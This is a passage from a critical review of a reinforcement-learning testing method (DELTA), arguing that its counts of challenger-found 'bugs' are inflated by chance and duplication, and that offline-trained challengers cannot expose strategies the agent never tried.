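Suppose the challenger's lead is normally distributed across starts, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When δ is 0, the share of starts that count as bugs is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

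| Challenger's average lead | Starts the challenger wins | Starts the original agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.1σ | 46% | 54% |
| −0.5σ | 31% | 69% |

Two equally good agents would each have 5,000 "bugs" in 10,000 random starts. A clearly worse challenger, trailing by 0.5σ on average, would still expose 3,100. A search that favours starts where the challenger wins would report more.

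In the Acrobot experiments, all three kinds of challenger had slightly lower average returns than the original agent, yet this task produced the most bugs. BC challengers are trained to imitate the agent rather than to earn higher returns, but they still led to over 1,000 bugs in four of the five tasks. In MountainCar, CQL challengers had the highest average return, but BCQ challengers led to 75% more bugs.

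Imitators can win by chance because small errors build up over a long run. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to copy a deterministic walking agent from 1,000 recorded runs. The copies got steadily better at predicting single actions, but their returns swung wildly, even between copies one training update apart. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) gave trained agents one more update, using a different random batch of data each time. The resulting returns had a standard deviation of about 234 points in Hopper and 799 in Walker2D. The BCQ challengers' average leads over the original agents were only 42 and 79 points. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different simulators and training methods, but it suggests that chance could account for many of the wins.

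Many of the bugs are also near copies of one another. He and colleagues grouped the original agent's trajectories from the bug-triggering starts by similarity. The 3,752 bugs in MountainCar fell into three or four patterns of behaviour. The number of patterns depends heavily on how similar two trajectories must be to count as one pattern. In Hopper, it ranged from 57 to 1,030. A developer would learn more from one clip per pattern, with the size of the reward gap, than from the total number of bugs.

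A minimum gap would remove trivial wins but would not make the count of wins a fair comparison. With δ equal to σ, two equally good agents would each still beat the other on 16% of starts. To find out which agent is better, a developer could run both on the same random set of starts and report the average gap and each agent's number of wins. He and colleagues don't report how many starts their search tried or how many the original agent won.

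The missing number of starts matters even more for the experiment in which random gusts of wind push the Hopper robot. Both agents ran five times from each start, and a bug required a statistically significant lead (p < 0.05). DELTA reported 88 bugs, and the best other tool reported 32. But this test flags nearly 5% of starts even when the two agents are equally good, so about 1,800 starts would produce 88 bugs by chance. Rerunning the flagged starts with new random gusts would show how many of the leads were real.

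### When the challenger does not win

An agent may be far from optimal even if a challenger fails to beat it, contrary to what He et al. argue. For example, a challenger that is an exact copy of a terrible agent would tie with it from every start and find no bugs.

A challenger that learns only from the agent's own records can come close to being such a copy. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic task with a finite number of states, a simple form of BCQ does at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that produced the records. But if those records come from one deterministic agent, they contain only one action for each state, so this form of BCQ can match the agent but never beat it. In larger tasks, the challenger can try actions that the agent took in similar states, but it has no evidence about a strategy that the agent never tried. For example, if a taxi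 agent always drives around the city centre, the challenger can't learn from its records that a tunnel would be faster.

The theory of offline learning supports this objection. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), a policy that learns from one driver's records is not guaranteed to outperform that driver. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that improvement is impossible without further assumptions if the records leave out essential parts of what the best policy would do.

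He and colleagues acknowledge that a challenger may miss real weaknesses where the safety test explored too little, and they recommend thorough testing. However, more testing adds new states but no alternative actions, because the same agent still chooses every action. Making the agent take occasional random actions in the simulator would provide some of these alternatives.

An independently trained agent would be a stronger check. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a separately trained policy completed the task from the same start, which showed that the crash was avoidable. Researchers can often download such a policy for a standard task, but a taxi company would probably have to train one.

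Some tests need no second agent. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's results in a state with its results in an easier version of that state, such as the same road with one car removed. If the agent earns less reward in the easier version in each of several runs, it must be making a mistake there. Starting some training runs from these states clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of six tasks, slightly reduced it in two others, and gave mixed results in the remaining two.

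The method in *Decictor* (2024) changes a traffic scene in ways that leave the best route unaffected, then checks whether a self-driving system still takes that route. In some cases, the system left the best route because it had mistaken a moving vehicle for a parked one. Both approaches avoid the limits of the agent's own records, but they require knowing in advance what makes a state easier or which route is best.
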